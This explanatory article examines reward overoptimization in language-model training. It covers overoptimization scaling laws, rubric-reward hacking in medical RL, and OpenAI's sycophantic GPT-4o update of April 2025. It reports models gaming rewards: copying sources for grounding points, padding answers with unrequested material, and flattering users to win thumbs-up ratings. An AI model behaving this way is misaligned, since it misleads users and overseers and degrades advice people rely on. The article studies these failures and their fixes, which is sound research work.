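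The gated agent averaged 28.2% across the six benchmarks, against 33.9% for the 3-billion-parameter Search-R1. It was about two points ahead on two of them and 25 points behind on PopQA, whose questions are about obscure subjects. These scores are doubtful, though, because Verma reports 61.1% on the TriviaQA benchmark, which matches 22 right answers out of 36 but no whole number out of 500.

### The eval with 36 questions

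For a while, Verma used about 36 questions per benchmark to choose among saved versions of the agent. One version, saved at step 750 of a later run, scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on another benchmark, Natural Questions. On 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and some versions with similar scores switched ranks.

The 95% interval around a score near 50% is about 16 points either way with 36 questions and about 4 with 500. Noise makes some scores too high and others too low, but both of these were too high, probably because Verma had picked them for being high. Suppose ten versions each had a true accuracy of 55%, and the errors in their scores were independent. On 36 questions, the best of the ten would score about 68% on average. Real versions answer the same questions, so their errors are partly shared, which makes the upward bias smaller but doesn't remove it.

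The larger eval confirmed that the run Verma had thought best was the best, but its accuracy remains uncertain. Two evals, each with 500 questions per benchmark, gave the same model averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a gap much too large to be sampling noise. Verma suspects a difference in the setup, such as the description of the search tool or the code that extracts answers, and declines to choose between the figures. The ungated agent had reached 26.8% at step 500, before it got worse, so whether the gated agent beat that score depends on which figure is right.

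### The same curve with a known truth

Developers can rarely see when reward and quality diverge, because they have no perfect measure of quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by treating one reward model's scores as correct by definition. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and predicted which of two answers a person would prefer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

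They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so no weights change. The other way was RL. To measure how far each method had moved the model from its starting point, they used the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are the same. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

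best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the true gain over the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain.

The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to zero at twice that distance. For RL, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

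Take α = 1, with β = 0.25 for a weak proxy and 0.20 for a better one. These values are made up, but the KL figures follow from n:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | True gain, weak proxy | True gain, better proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

The best number of answers to choose from is about 150 with the weak proxy and about 1,400 with the better one. Going past the peak is called overoptimization, and it is hard to notice because the proxy's score of the chosen answer keeps rising. RL is even more sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to 20.

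Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it with n up to 60,000. As the proxies grew, β fell smoothly, while in RL α hardly changed, so the true score peaked later and higher with a larger proxy. More data also helped, though less regularly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the same proxy but peaked at nearly the same KL. Penalizing drift from the starting model worked like stopping early and did not improve the true score at any given distance from that model.

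A fall like this probably comes from the move towards unfamiliar answers that Wang and colleagues describe. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, because this was true of the answers it trained on, and then give high scores to answers far longer than any of those. Something similar probably happened with grounding in Verma's run. A grounded answer is more likely to be right when the agent is trying to be right, but much less so once the agent can earn points just by copying. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, then half of any gain on the proxy is luck and half is real, so true quality still rises.

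One limit of the experiment is that the gold model stands in for people, so its mistakes count as truth. The proxies were also the same kind of model as the gold one, so they may agree with it more than they would with people. But the pattern also appears in other setups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a reward model. The same rise and fall happens when written rubrics serve as the reward.

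### What an imperfect reward costs

Work from 2026 has filled in some of what Gao and colleagues left open, starting with the effect of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show that in a simplified model the best possible gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Moving further from the starting model therefore helps only until K reaches about log M. They tested the data part of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It fitted well, though for the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √log M. The gain grows slowly with data in both cases. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. The tests used best-of-n and a calculated stand-in for RL, and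 did not train a model.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, work out how much true reward a developer loses by training on a proxy. The loss depends on e^(error/λ), where the error is how much the proxy overrates an answer and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Compared with training on the true reward, overrating an answer by 0.5 multiplies its odds by about 1.6 when λ = 1 and by about 148 when λ = 0.1. Averaging several proxies reduces the loss if their errors cancel out. The errors wouldn't cancel out for a fault like Verma's, because if five graders all reward grounding in wrong answers, their average does too.

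They also found that best-of-n came close to the largest gain possible at each distance, while two common RL algorithms, including GRPO, fell well short. RL may therefore cause more drift than necessary for a given improvement.

Accuracy starts to fall sooner when more of the answers the grader accepts at the beginning are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives the true success rate as p(1 − q), where p is the share of answers the grader accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 30% to 60%, the true rate falls from 35% to 32%. In the paper's training runs, when q started at 0.5, accuracy fell from the beginning as acceptance rose. When q started at 0.3, both rose for a while before accuracy fell, as in Verma's run. When q started at 0.1, both rose throughout the experiment.

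*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) is a better-controlled counterpart to Verma's run. It trained models of the same size, 4 billion parameters, to explain the decisions of software that enforces access rules, a task where a program can check each explanation exactly. It compared this exact grader with seven others, each with one deliberate flaw. Training with a grader that was too lenient about whether an explanation was sufficient lowered true reward in every repeated run, although in some runs the drop was small enough to be chance. Another lenient grader lowered it more.

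### Errors that help

Some mistakes in a reward make training faster. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains why in a simplified RL setting, where the push on each answer is its probability times its advantage, which here is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose the best answer scores 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer scores 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and all other answers score −1. The average is about −0.82, so the push is 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.162 for the mediocre answer and 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.0018 for the best one. The model moves to the mediocre answer first. As the average then rises towards 0.8, the best answer's advantage shrinks towards 0.2, and progress can stall for a very long time. If the grader wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 instead, the model moves directly to the best one.

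Other errors make almost no difference. If a bad answer's score is wrong but still below average, training will usually push the model away from that answer. An error on an answer the model almost never gives also does little at first, but its effect can grow quickly as training makes the answer more common, which is how the empty answer in the 100-task example could start at 1% and take over.

Shang and colleagues tested the idea by training a small model to follow two instructions at once. They gave it either half a point for each instruction or one point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, the model could end up following only the easy one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally hard, it usually learned both with either reward. There were exceptions, including a case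 where the model learned both with partial credit but not with the all-or-nothing reward.

Verma had the opposite experience and switched from pass-or-fail scoring to F1 because, in too many groups of attempts, every attempt got the same score. The two results are compatible because partial credit helps when the model almost never fully succeeds, but can hurt when it sometimes does and half-successes are much more common. A developer can check which situation applies by sampling the model's answers before training.

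Developers often judge a reward model by how often it ranks answers as people do. This measure treats every error as equally harmful. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models each and found that a version that ignores errors unlikely to do harm usually predicted the results better. However, its correlation with the true improvement stayed below 0.4.

### When to stop training

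Gao's formulas give the best stopping point only if you already know α and β, and finding those requires a trusted measure of quality. A developer who has such a measure can track it during training instead of using the formulas. In Verma's run, the measure was exact match on held-out questions, and the version worth keeping was from around step 500.

The eval needs enough questions to detect a fall in accuracy. A drop from 26.8% to 19.9% is about 2.6 standard errors on 500 questions, but only 0.7 on 36, which is too small to distinguish from noise. Verma also found that scores trailed changes in the model by roughly 50 to 100 steps, and advises against ending a run because of a few bad steps, though the lag will differ between setups. A flat reward can mean that improvement hasn't shown up yet. It can also mean that all the attempts at each task are getting the same score, in which case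 the tasks or the reward need changing. If the reward is rising while held-out accuracy falls, Verma advises stopping to check which component of the reward is responsible for the rise.

A developer can also set a limit on drift before starting. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, the limit should grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3 units of KL. The formula applies to rewards learned from comparisons, so it doesn't give a limit for a hand-written reward like Verma's.

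When a developer uses held-out scores to choose which version to keep, the chosen version's score will be a little too high, so the reported score should come from questions that weren't used to choose it.

Stopping early keeps the gains so far, but further gains require a better reward. If the reward is learned, one way to improve it is to collect new comparisons of the current model's answers and train a new proxy on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new proxy, would add β × d × log k to the true gain at distance d and move the peak k times as far out. They assumed that every new proxy would be as good as the first, which they had not tested.

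## Physicians' rubrics used first as an eval and then as a reward

Verma could reward the search agent for matching a reference answer. Medical advice has no single reference answer, because many replies to a worried parent can be good, so developers score the replies with a rubric written for each question. In May 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a large set of rubrics written by physicians, as an eval. By July, researchers were using similar rubrics, including some from HealthBench, as a reward.

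### HealthBench as an eval

HealthBench consists of 5,000 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a patient or clinician, each ending with a message the model must answer. According to HLTH (2025), a health-technology publisher, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build it, and its rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. The news site TechRound reports that a response can earn up to 10 points for meeting a criterion, or lose points if the criterion describes something harmful.

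OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 acts as the grader and decides, for each criterion, whether the reply meets it. The score for one conversation is

score = (points for criteria met − penalties triggered) / (all the points on offer)

Suppose a rubric has three criteria worth 10, 7 and 5 points and one penalty of 6. A reply that meets the first and third criteria but triggers the penalty gets a score of (10 + 5 − 6)/22, or 0.41. The eval's result is the average score over all conversations.

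### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such scores as a training reward in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini graded 16 of the model's answers during training. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met, with a weight of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a listed mistake. In a second version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single mark out of ten.

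The second version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than a model trained on marks that the same grader gave without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues also trained on HealthBench itself, using 3,500 of its conversations and holding out 1,000 for testing. Training with the physicians' rubrics led to a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for model-written rubrics based on reference answers and 23.9% for marks given without a rubric.

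Rubrics were clearly a better reward than vague marks. But in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so a habit it wrongly scored highly would have raised both scores. The team's other result, a gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions, is harder to explain by the shared grader.

### A grader that credits what isn't there

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much of a rise in rubric score is real. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and again on science questions, each time with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so any gap between the panel's score and the training grader's came from the change of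 grader. On medical criteria, the weak grader agreed with the panel 83% of the time and the strong one 92%.

Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training grader were rejected by all three panel models. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

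HealthBench scores differed in the same way. The score of the model trained with the weak grader rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. Gao and colleagues had found this rise and fall with learned reward models. The model trained with the strong grader finished at 31.6%.

The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the answer met only part of a criterion. In the second, it only implied the required point or left out the required reason. In the third, it made a related but different point or merely touched on the topic. The strong grader made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

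The panel can also be wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical experts, the strong grader scored 80.2 out of 100 for agreement, the panel's members scored 79.7 to 80.9, and the weak grader scored 76.3. The weak grader was therefore about four points behind the strong one on ordinary answers, but when the graders were used as training rewards, it gave about seven times as many wrong credits, by the panel's count.

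In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested graders on 1,000 answers that had earned credit for some criterion. They first had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion but keep the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the rubric required the reply to ask where the patient lived, and the grader accepted a reply that only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions. When Fan and Yoon used these two graders to train a model on HealthBench, its reward rose while its score from three stronger graders fell.

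### A rubric that leaves things out

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether a grader that applies the rubric correctly is enough. They took the medical model trained with the strong grader and compared its answers with those of the untrained model. With the rubric in hand, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

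| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight goes to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and only 9% to things it should avoid. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could be bloated or wrong. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Answers that met more of the "contains" criteria made more claims, including more wrong ones, although the share of claims that were wrong barely changed.

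The model also never saw the rubrics during training, so it had to guess what they contained. When shown the criteria, the untrained model earned about 75% of the available medical reward from the panel, roughly twice the most that the model trained with the weak grader reached without them. The easiest way to guess is probably to write down everything a rubric might include.

The comparison should be read with caution because no physician took part in it, and because the models, when rating answers without a rubric, were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That instruction accounts for part of the fall, though most patients would probably agree with it.

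HealthBench puts more of its weight, about 22%, on things to avoid, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this explains the milder results on its questions. That can't explain the ratings in the last column, because neither the training nor those ratings used HealthBench's rubrics. A simpler explanation is that answers lengthened less on HealthBench questions, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

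About three quarters of HealthBench's weight still goes to content. When OpenAI released the benchmark, it said that models "already outperform experts" at writing these replies, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Part of that lead may come from models writing longer replies than a doctor would.

### Coverage up, appropriateness down

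*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a larger fall. The researchers trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics, three times each, and scored them on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the ones used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used. These criteria measure whether the reply makes the right decision for this user, for instance by stating an emergency referral clearly.

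In the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in a wordy answer.

How far appropriateness falls depends on the grader. The researchers graded with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agrees with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale up to 1). With a grader from the same family as the training grader, coverage rose by 17.7 points and appropriateness fell by only 8.2.

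They also trained models for science, dialogue and writing. Two models compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's, without a rubric and without knowing which was which. For this comparison across fields, the appropriateness score came from four general criteria, such as whether the answer addresses the main request first and leaves out needless material.

| Field | Untrained model preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained model preferred, GPT-5.6-luna | Change in appropriateness |
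|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1% | 90% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0% | 1% | +16.0 |

The percentages leave out ties. Rubric training worked in writing. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly, even though the model's appropriateness fell, mostly because of needless material. A judge giving one overall verdict can decide that a fuller answer is worth the extra reading. The two judges disagreed about this in science, so whether the training helped there depends on how much length a reader will accept. The researchers don't know why writing avoided this problem. They suggest that a writing model may work extra material into the piece, while the other models add it at the end.

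### How a sum pays for length

A made-up rubric for the feverish baby gives 10 points if the reply clearly tells the parent when a fever needs emergency care. Ten other criteria give 3 points each for mentioning something useful, such as fluids, light clothing or how to take a temperature. The maximum score is 40.

A short reply gives the emergency advice and mentions three of the ten other things, so it scores 19/40, or 0.475. A long reply buries the emergency advice and loses those 10 points, but it mentions nine of the other things and scores 27/40, or 0.675. Each further mention adds 0.075, however little it helps the parent. Extra paragraphs and false statements lose no points because no criterion covers them.

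*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests real rubrics for this fault by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measuring how the reward changes on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and adding correct material that nobody had asked for raised it by 22.7. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, less than the change of about 1.1 from rephrasing an answer.

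A rubric's weights can misstate how much each criterion counts in training, even when the grader is right. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that when a grader gives scores instead of a yes or no, the gap between the scores for meeting and missing a criterion varies from one criterion to another. If two criteria have equal weight, but meeting one raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting the other raises its score from 0.4 to 0.6, the first counts four times as much in training.

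### Testing the repairs

The most direct fix is a stronger grader. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, though, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric. Fan and Yoon keep a cheaper grader but have it score each criterion separately on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. They use the lowest of the three scores as the credit. Their full method, which also rewrites unclear criteria during training, gained 2.5 to 3.2 points on HealthBench's hard subset.

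In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the grader unchanged but randomly ignore 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer to a question. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time. Late in training, ignoring about half the criteria raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from a stronger grader by 2 points on hard HealthBench questions and by 7 points on science questions. Gains in smaller models were less consistent, and one setting gave none. Some rubrics state the same requirement several times, so the researchers also tried dropping similar criteria together. If three criteria repeat a requirement, dropping each with a 50% chance removes all three in one step out of eight, while dropping them as a block removes them in half of the steps. Dropping similar criteria together did better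 at every model size.

Dropout mostly slowed the decline, since the best scores during training were about the same with and without it. On the hard HealthBench questions, the ordinary run peaked at 31.2%, and the dropout run averaged 30.1% late in training. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a slightly better score, but the stronger grader used to find the peak cost 20 times as much as the training grader.

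Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns what the rubrics require. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak grader's score kept rising until about the end of training, so it didn't show that the panel's score had peaked.

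Dropout also can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria before training starts. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a second confirms that it is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch it, for up to seven rounds. For example, a rubric that asks only for the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that put Paris in Asia. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, against 74.0% for the best competing method. Models trained on them came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. These results are encouraging but indirect, because none of them shows whether reward and answer quality diverge during training.

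*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes protocol-level rubrics as a fix. A model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, each covering one stage of a medical decision, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets all of the group's criteria. Each group also has a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care.

In the baby example, suppose the first group holds the emergency advice and two of the mentions, worth 16 points together, and two other groups hold four mentions each, worth 12 points per group. If the short reply makes both mentions in the first group, it now scores 16/40, or 0.40. The long reply misses the emergency advice and one mention in the last group, so it scores 12/40, or 0.30. But if the long reply adds that tenth mention, its score rises to 24/40, or 0.60, and it beats the short one. Points from different groups still add up, so enough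 extra material can make up for missing the emergency advice.

The measured results for the smaller model fit this:

| Medical training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
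| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Ordinary sum plus one criterion on staying with the question | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Protocol-level rubrics plus that criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate, so length alone isn't the problem. Protocol-level rubrics recovered about 11 points, but so did a simpler method, the single mark out of ten that Gunjal and colleagues had already tried in 2025. In science, where the criteria require real derivations, the protocol-level rubrics did better than either simpler method.

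The table also provides evidence on a disagreement about the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues blame what rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mostly blames adding up the rubric points. Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 points, and keeping the sum but adding one missing criterion recovered 8.2, so both explanations seem partly right. The researchers don't count the extra criterion as part of their method because it nearly duplicates the appropriateness test. Even with both changes, the trained model remained 11 points below the untrained one.

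The best medical result came from a method without RL. The researchers trained the same model to imitate a published set of answers, each chosen by rubric score as the best of six. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its coverage of 35.1 matched that of the protocol-level rubrics. The comparison isn't quite fair, since another model may have written those answers, and the method lowered the model's score on a medical exam benchmark by 5.7 points. But selecting among six finished answers can only favour faults that are already in them, whereas RL kept pushing the model towards whatever the rubric rewarded.

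## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Rubrics are expensive to write, but chatbot users rate replies for free. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and in April 2025 OpenAI used those ratings as a reward when training an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a second account, based on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

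### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished on April 25. Users complained right away about sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

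OpenAI's staff watched the feedback over the weekend and had decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night they changed the system prompt. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the hacker Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have extracted both versions. By his account, OpenAI replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid ungrounded flattery. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

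The previous version, from late March, was also flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about this in "the last couple of" updates. But OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding, so it returned hundreds of millions of people to it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. Most users had the April update for only about three days, so it can't explain most of these cases.

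### How an extra reward can reverse the result

OpenAI trains the model first to imitate good answers, then with reinforcement learning on several rewards at once. The rewards cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written policy on how its models should behave. OpenAI says that the choice of rewards and their relative weights shape the final behaviour, but gives no figures.

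The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. They involved user feedback, newer data and memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from a person's earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

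A reward can lose influence even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes a candid reply and a flattering reply to the question about the cafe. The primary reward has a weight of 1 and scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The thumbs signal has a weight of 0.4 and scores them 0.4 and 0.9. Another new signal, for matching the user's tone, has the same weight and scores them 0.5 and 0.9.

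| Rewards in use (invented weights and scores) | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candid |
| Primary and thumbs | 0.80 + 0.16 = 0.96 | 0.50 + 0.36 = 0.86 | Candid |
| Primary and tone | 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00 | 0.50 + 0.36 = 0.86 | Candid |
| All three | 0.80 + 0.16 + 0.20 = 1.16 | 0.50 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.22 | Flattering |

A developer who tested each new signal separately would see the candid reply win both times. With all three signals combined, the flattering reply wins, because the primary reward then has only 56% of the total weight. The flattering reply's narrow margin doesn't reduce how strongly training reinforces it, because Group Relative Policy Optimization gives the winner of a group of two replies an advantage of +1 whether it wins by 0.30 or 0.06.

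A gate like Verma's would have prevented the reversal in this example by counting the new signals only in proportion to the primary score. The candid reply would then get 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.36, or about 1.09, and the flattering one would get 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.72, or 0.86.

Two other causes may have contributed. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' clicks and that GPT-4o learned to exploit it, since RL tends to increase whichever reward is easiest to increase. Lambert also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, as ChatGPT users do when they rate answers.

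### What each review showed

OpenAI ran four kinds of review before releasing an update. Its offline evals, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The April update's results generally looked good, even on the evals that tested behaviour.

The safety evals could block a launch, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to cause harm, along with how it handled high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had some evals for deception and made-up facts, which it used mainly to track progress. The updated model came from a handful of candidates that had scored highest on intelligence and safety, so neither set of scores gave OpenAI a reason to stop the launch.

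OpenAI then ran A/B tests with a small number of users, measuring thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The version that became the April update, known internally as HH, did best. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The last review was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff who know the Model Spec well talk to the model and judge how it feels. Some said that HH felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources, however, say that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, some OpenAI staff had already identified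 the problem but had no measurement to support their view.

OpenAI launched the update because the test users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting evals and A/B tests override the vibe checks. Lambert is more sympathetic, because models often feel odd, it is hard to pin down what is wrong with them, and OpenAI had to weigh a few people's unease against on the order of hundreds of other signals.

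### Why the A/B test could not correct the reward

An A/B test is usually a good check on a reward because it uses real people instead of a grader. Here the reward and the test both relied on the same people's immediate approval. A thumbs-up may reflect how good an answer was, how pleasant it was to read, or both. If making answers more pleasant is easier than making them better, training on thumbs ratings makes them more pleasant, and an A/B test that counts those ratings records the change as an improvement. In the invented example, the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.9 and the other reply 0.4, and the A/B test would also rank the flattering reply higher. Testing more users would reduce the noise in the result but not this bias.

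The A/B test could have caught GPT-4o exploiting a reward model that predicted clicks badly, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because real users would have disliked the result. But the test users liked HH, so the reward was probably quite good at predicting approval. OpenAI's mistake was to treat approval as a sign that the model was helping people, so Lambert's explanation is at most partial.

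The timing of feedback mattered too. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users who rate a reply as soon as they read it can't report doubts that develop later. Goldman, for example, enjoyed it when ChatGPT called her outline "amazing" and "a game-changer", until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

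OpenAI also measured whether people came back, which covers a longer period, but flattery can raise that number too. In a month-long study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, but the finding makes frequent use a poor measure of benefit. Companies that retrain on live user reactions every few hours have the same problem and less time to notice it.

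### A written rule without a test

OpenAI had already decided that its models should not flatter people. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Goldman that the Model Spec has an entire section on this. Anthropic had shown that developers could test for sycophancy by building an eval for it in 2022. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance, but had not included them in its pre-release review.

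The structure of the reviews helps explain the gap. The evals that could block a launch focused mainly on malicious users, rather than people who simply enjoy flattery. A looser process covered personality. OpenAI also says that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had been much less common a year earlier and wasn't a primary focus. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (Jessica, 2025), a post on a statistics blog, calls it naive to separate personality from safety, because people were already discussing how chatbots can persuade users of false things. It concedes that the effects of a change in tone are harder to predict than the effects of giving someone dangerous information.

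### What OpenAI promised and what changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evals to its release process and to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on proxy measurements or testers' judgments, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase, better evals of whether models follow the Model Spec, and announcements of even subtle updates. In its first statement, OpenAI had also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback.

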